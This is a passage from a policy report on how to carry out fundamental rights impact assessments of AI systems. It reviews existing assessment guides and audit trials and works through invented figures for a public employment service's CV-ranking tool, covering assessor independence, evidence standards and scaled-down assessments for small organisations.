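Public bodies that have to carry out the AI Act's assessment can use *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights. In the first four of its five phases, an organisation plans the assessment, assesses and reduces the risks, decides whether to deploy the system and publishes a summary, and then monitors the effects. The fifth phase, consultation with affected people, runs through all the others.

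A companion training module, ECNL's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, lists signs of a weak assessment, such as a verdict of "minimal risk" without evidence or text that seems to justify a decision already made. In the same module, Ioana Tuta of the Danish Institute recommends checking whether the team had a mandate to advise against deployment. Experts commented on the guide, but ECNL mentions no trial of it on a real system, so it is unclear whether an official who follows it finds more harms than one who only fills in the six items of Article 27.

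*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) presents a process for outside assessors. The assessor interviews everyone from the organisation's leaders to the people the system affects, and collects data, code and documents. A grid describes four levels of practice for each stage of the system's life, and the assessor gives separate ratings for how the team worked and what it produced. The assessor then gives the whole system one of four grades. One grade means the assessor had too little access to judge, so a company can't pass by withholding its records.

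Two of the researchers tried the process on two systems. Four employees of a private firm described a tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had built partly because its leaders wanted to show they were doing something with AI. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, who disliked the tool, and the firm never deployed it. At a public agency, seven people discussed a tool for allocating housing assistance. One of the tool's users wanted to know its later effects but had no way to find out.

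These findings are useful, and an assessment at the planning stage might have saved the firm money. But the trial tested only part of the process. The researchers collected no data or performance figures from either system and interviewed nobody in need of housing. They had also used the first system to help design the grid, so the grid was likely to fit that system. Six outside experts found the process broadly sound after a ten-minute presentation, though one couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to it. PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services, part-funded the research.

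*Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) presents an audit aimed mainly at projects that claim to use AI for the public good. The auditor interviews the project's organisational lead twice and its technical lead twice, asking 218 questions in all. The questions cover how the project is supposed to achieve its goal, who helped design it, what harms its owners foresaw and how much energy it uses. The auditor then rates the project against 32 criteria on a five-point scale from green to red.

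The team first tried the audit on a project at its own institute and revised the flow and wording of the interviews. It then completed two more audits and plans to apply the method to 15 projects. The main lesson so far is that even projects with similar aims need some different questions. The paper doesn't report ratings from the audits or any check on whether two auditors would choose the same colours. Interviews with affected people are optional, so a project could get good ratings because its staff present it favourably.

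None of these trials shows that an assessment reduced harm. Some parts of the methods are still worth borrowing, especially the mandate to say no, the grade for inadequate access and the question of how a project is supposed to achieve its goal.

### Who should carry out the assessment

The team assessing the employment service needs someone who can design and test a measure, someone who can run the system and read its logs, someone trained in human rights, and someone who knows how local employers hire. Few people have all these skills, but a small team can hire people with the missing skills by the day.

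Assessors can easily underestimate how much local knowledge they need. *Guidance on HRIA of Digital Activities* (Kernell and Veiberg, 2020) describes research on online attacks against human rights defenders in Guatemala. Calling an indigenous activist a "terrorist" did not break Facebook's rules, but in Guatemala the word recalls the government's genocidal campaign against indigenous peoples in the 1980s. An assessor who didn't know this history would probably have classed the posts as ordinary insults.

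Kernell and Veiberg recommend a team that is independent of the company, partly because its findings can give more influence to staff who already work on human rights there. FRA similarly concludes that self-assessment works only alongside well-resourced independent oversight. One expert Kim and colleagues interviewed objected that internal teams know the business and the system better. That is often true, so insiders should supply the facts while an outsider chooses the measures and signs the findings.

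An outside assessor isn't independent if its next contract depends on favorable findings. The employment service should agree on the fee in advance and pay it regardless of the result, and another body, such as the state audit office, should choose the assessor. The contract should bar the assessor from selling fixes for the problems it finds. It should also give the assessor the right to publish the assessment, because the institutions that commissioned the Eticas audits described earlier never released them.

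Assessors also need data that organisations may not have. Some of FRA's interviewees in public benefits couldn't test for bias because they had no information on sensitive characteristics or didn't know how to handle it. The employment service knows its users' ages but would need a voluntary survey to learn their ethnicity. A statistics office could hold the survey answers and give the service only totals for each group. The service should secure access to the assistant's logs and earlier versions in the purchase contract, because the developer has more reason to agree before the sale.

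### How much evidence a claim needs

An assessment usually makes several kinds of claim, and they need different evidence. These minimums would be reasonable for most systems.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The system could cause this harm | A causal path, plus a test of its first step or a similar case elsewhere | A list of risks from a language model |
| Someone has suffered the harm | A first-hand account, checked against any records | A story that several people repeat |
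| A certain share of people suffer it | A tested measure, a known sample and the number who refused to answer | A count of complaints |
| AI caused it | An estimate of what would have happened without the system, and a check on rival explanations | Two trends that coincide |
| Any effect is too small to matter | A margin of error that rules out the smallest effect worth acting on | "No significant effect" |
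| The harm is unacceptable | A threshold published in advance, or a named person's written reasons | A red square on a chart |

The team should record its value choices as it makes them. A deployer of an employment system told FRA that they had learned to pick a bias measure they could explain to non-technical colleagues, but that "with 10 different other metrics you can tell 10 different stories". For each choice, the team should log the options, who decided and why, and whether the main alternative would change the result. Any team member or person consulted who disagrees should be able to add a short statement, which the lead author may answer but not edit.

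Sometimes a harm can't be measured yet. This happens when people can't agree on even a provisional definition, when no instrument passes basic validity tests, when essential data don't exist, or when the study can't detect the smallest change that would matter. The employment service would have the last problem if it tried to measure trust. Suppose it surveyed 50 people at each of 40 offices, 20 that use the ranking and 20 that don't. If the correlation within offices were 0.02, as in the earlier sample-size example, trust would have to fall by about nine points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Surveying 500 people at each office would lower that only to about seven points, because the number of offices is the main limit.

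The report should then list the harm as "not yet measurable", explain why, say what data would help, and set a date to try again. In the meantime, the service can take simple precautions, such as telling every jobseeker how the ranking works.

### An assessment from start to finish

The table applies a full protocol to the employment service, with invented figures. Work begins six months before the launch.

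| Step | What the assessors do | At the employment service |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Agree which decision the assessment will inform and who can stop the system | After a year, the minister will decide whether all 40 offices get the ranking |
| Find harms | Use two taxonomies, incident records and open interviews, including with non-users | The team lists 26 harms, and a panel of jobseekers, caseworkers and employers gives priority to lost interviews, loss of trust and uniform letters |
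| Define | Write definitions with affected people, choose measures and publish thresholds | The minister will suspend the ranking if the best estimate is that people over 55 lose more than 1,000 interviews in a year |
| Record the starting point | Collect outcomes before the launch | The team records interview rates, surveys trust and stores 500 letters |
| Test the system | Run behavioural tests and repair clear faults | Older applicants rank four places below younger ones with the same CV, and a repair cuts the gap to less than one place |
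| Measure effects | Estimate what would have happened without the system | A lottery picks 20 offices to use the repaired ranking |
| Report | Write findings, add dissent and send the draft to those consulted | The panel has three weeks to comment |
| Decide | Obtain a written response to each finding | The minister replies within 30 days and publishes the reply with the report |
| Follow up | Check whether the agreed actions happened and worked | The team compares interview rates again after six months |

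The scope should allow assessors to study unexpected effects. Kernell and Veiberg give the example of a city where using facial recognition in some areas seems to increase violence in others. Assessors who studied only the areas with cameras would count the system as a success. Similarly, the employment service's team should be free to study applicants from outside the service if employers start to ignore those applicants.

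Reviews should happen on fixed dates as well as after certain events. The service should repeat the CV test whenever the developer changes the model, and reopen the assessment if it extends the ranking to new groups or if complaints suddenly rise. Slow harms may not trigger a review, so somebody should also repeat the main measurements every year. If a later version of the ranking goes to more offices, the service should keep some offices without it for comparison.

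### A model finding

A finding should separate what happened from why the assessors consider it bad. This invented example concerns lost interviews.

| Part | Finding |
|---|---|
| Harm | The ranking reduces older jobseekers' chances of an interview |
| Definition | Interviews that people over 55 would have got if employers had received unranked lists |
| Evidence | People over 55 got 9 interviews per 100 applications at offices with the ranking and 10 at the others. The margin of error for the difference is 0.6. With 150,000 applications at the offices that used the ranking, the loss is about 1,500 interviews in a year (range 600 to 2,400) |
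| Causal confidence | High that the ranking caused a loss, because a lottery chose the offices. Moderate for its size, because some employers received lists from both groups of offices |
| Value judgement | Employers held as many interviews as before, so younger people gained what older people lost. The team calls this a harm because older jobseekers stay unemployed longer and lose more from each missed chance |
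| Dissent | Two of the 12 panel members say school-leavers need interviews just as badly. An employer says the ranking rightly reflects out-of-date qualifications |
| Recommended action | Suspend the ranking within two weeks and offer the affected jobseekers extra time with a caseworker. The head of the service reports new interview rates after six months |

A reader who sides with the school-leavers can accept the evidence and still reject the recommendation. The employer's objection is partly factual, and the team could test it by comparing older and younger applicants with equally recent qualifications. The true loss could be as low as 600, which is below the minister's threshold. The minister's rule is based on the best estimate, so the ranking stops anyway, but publishing the range lets critics argue for a different rule.

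The loss arose even though the repair had cut the gap between matching CVs to less than one place. This can happen if many employers call only the first few names.

### Smaller organisations

Most small organisations cannot run a year-long trial with outside assessors, and participants in Kim and colleagues' study worried about the time and money that even interviews take. They suggested concentrating on high-risk uses, asking people only about the stages they know, and replacing some interviews with emails. If an organisation can do only one assessment, Kim and colleagues think it may be most valuable early on, when changing or dropping the project is still cheap. ENNHRI (2025), the network of European human rights institutions, argued that involving rights bodies early in writing the EU's template could make the process more cost-effective, because these bodies already have expertise and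 information about affected groups.

Small organisations also serve too few people to measure small effects. Suppose, using invented figures, that a town's employment service has 900 jobseekers over 55 who send ten applications each, and the service ranks half of those applications. The margin of error for the difference in interview rates between ranked and unranked applications would be at least 1.2 percentage points, so the service couldn't distinguish a one-point loss from chance. Ten such towns using the same product could pool their results and reduce the margin to about 0.4 points. They could also share the cost of one assessor, and each would then only need to check what differs locally, such as how many names employers read.

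A town on its own could still do a basic version in a couple of weeks. It would write down the decision and who can reverse it, run 200 pairs of CVs through the system, interview ten jobseekers and five employers, and have somebody outside the service read the draft. It would publish the findings, list the harms it couldn't measure and set a date for the next review. This could reveal a badly biased ranking or an employer who reads only the top of the list, but it wouldn't show how many interviews anyone had lost.

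The amount of work put into an assessment should depend on what people stand to lose as well as on the organisation's budget. A wrongful loss of benefits is just as serious in a small town as in a city. A small service that uses AI only to correct spelling in letters may need no more than a page of notes. If a small service can't afford even a basic assessment of an AI ranking that affects who gets a job, its caseworkers can keep drawing up the lists themselves.
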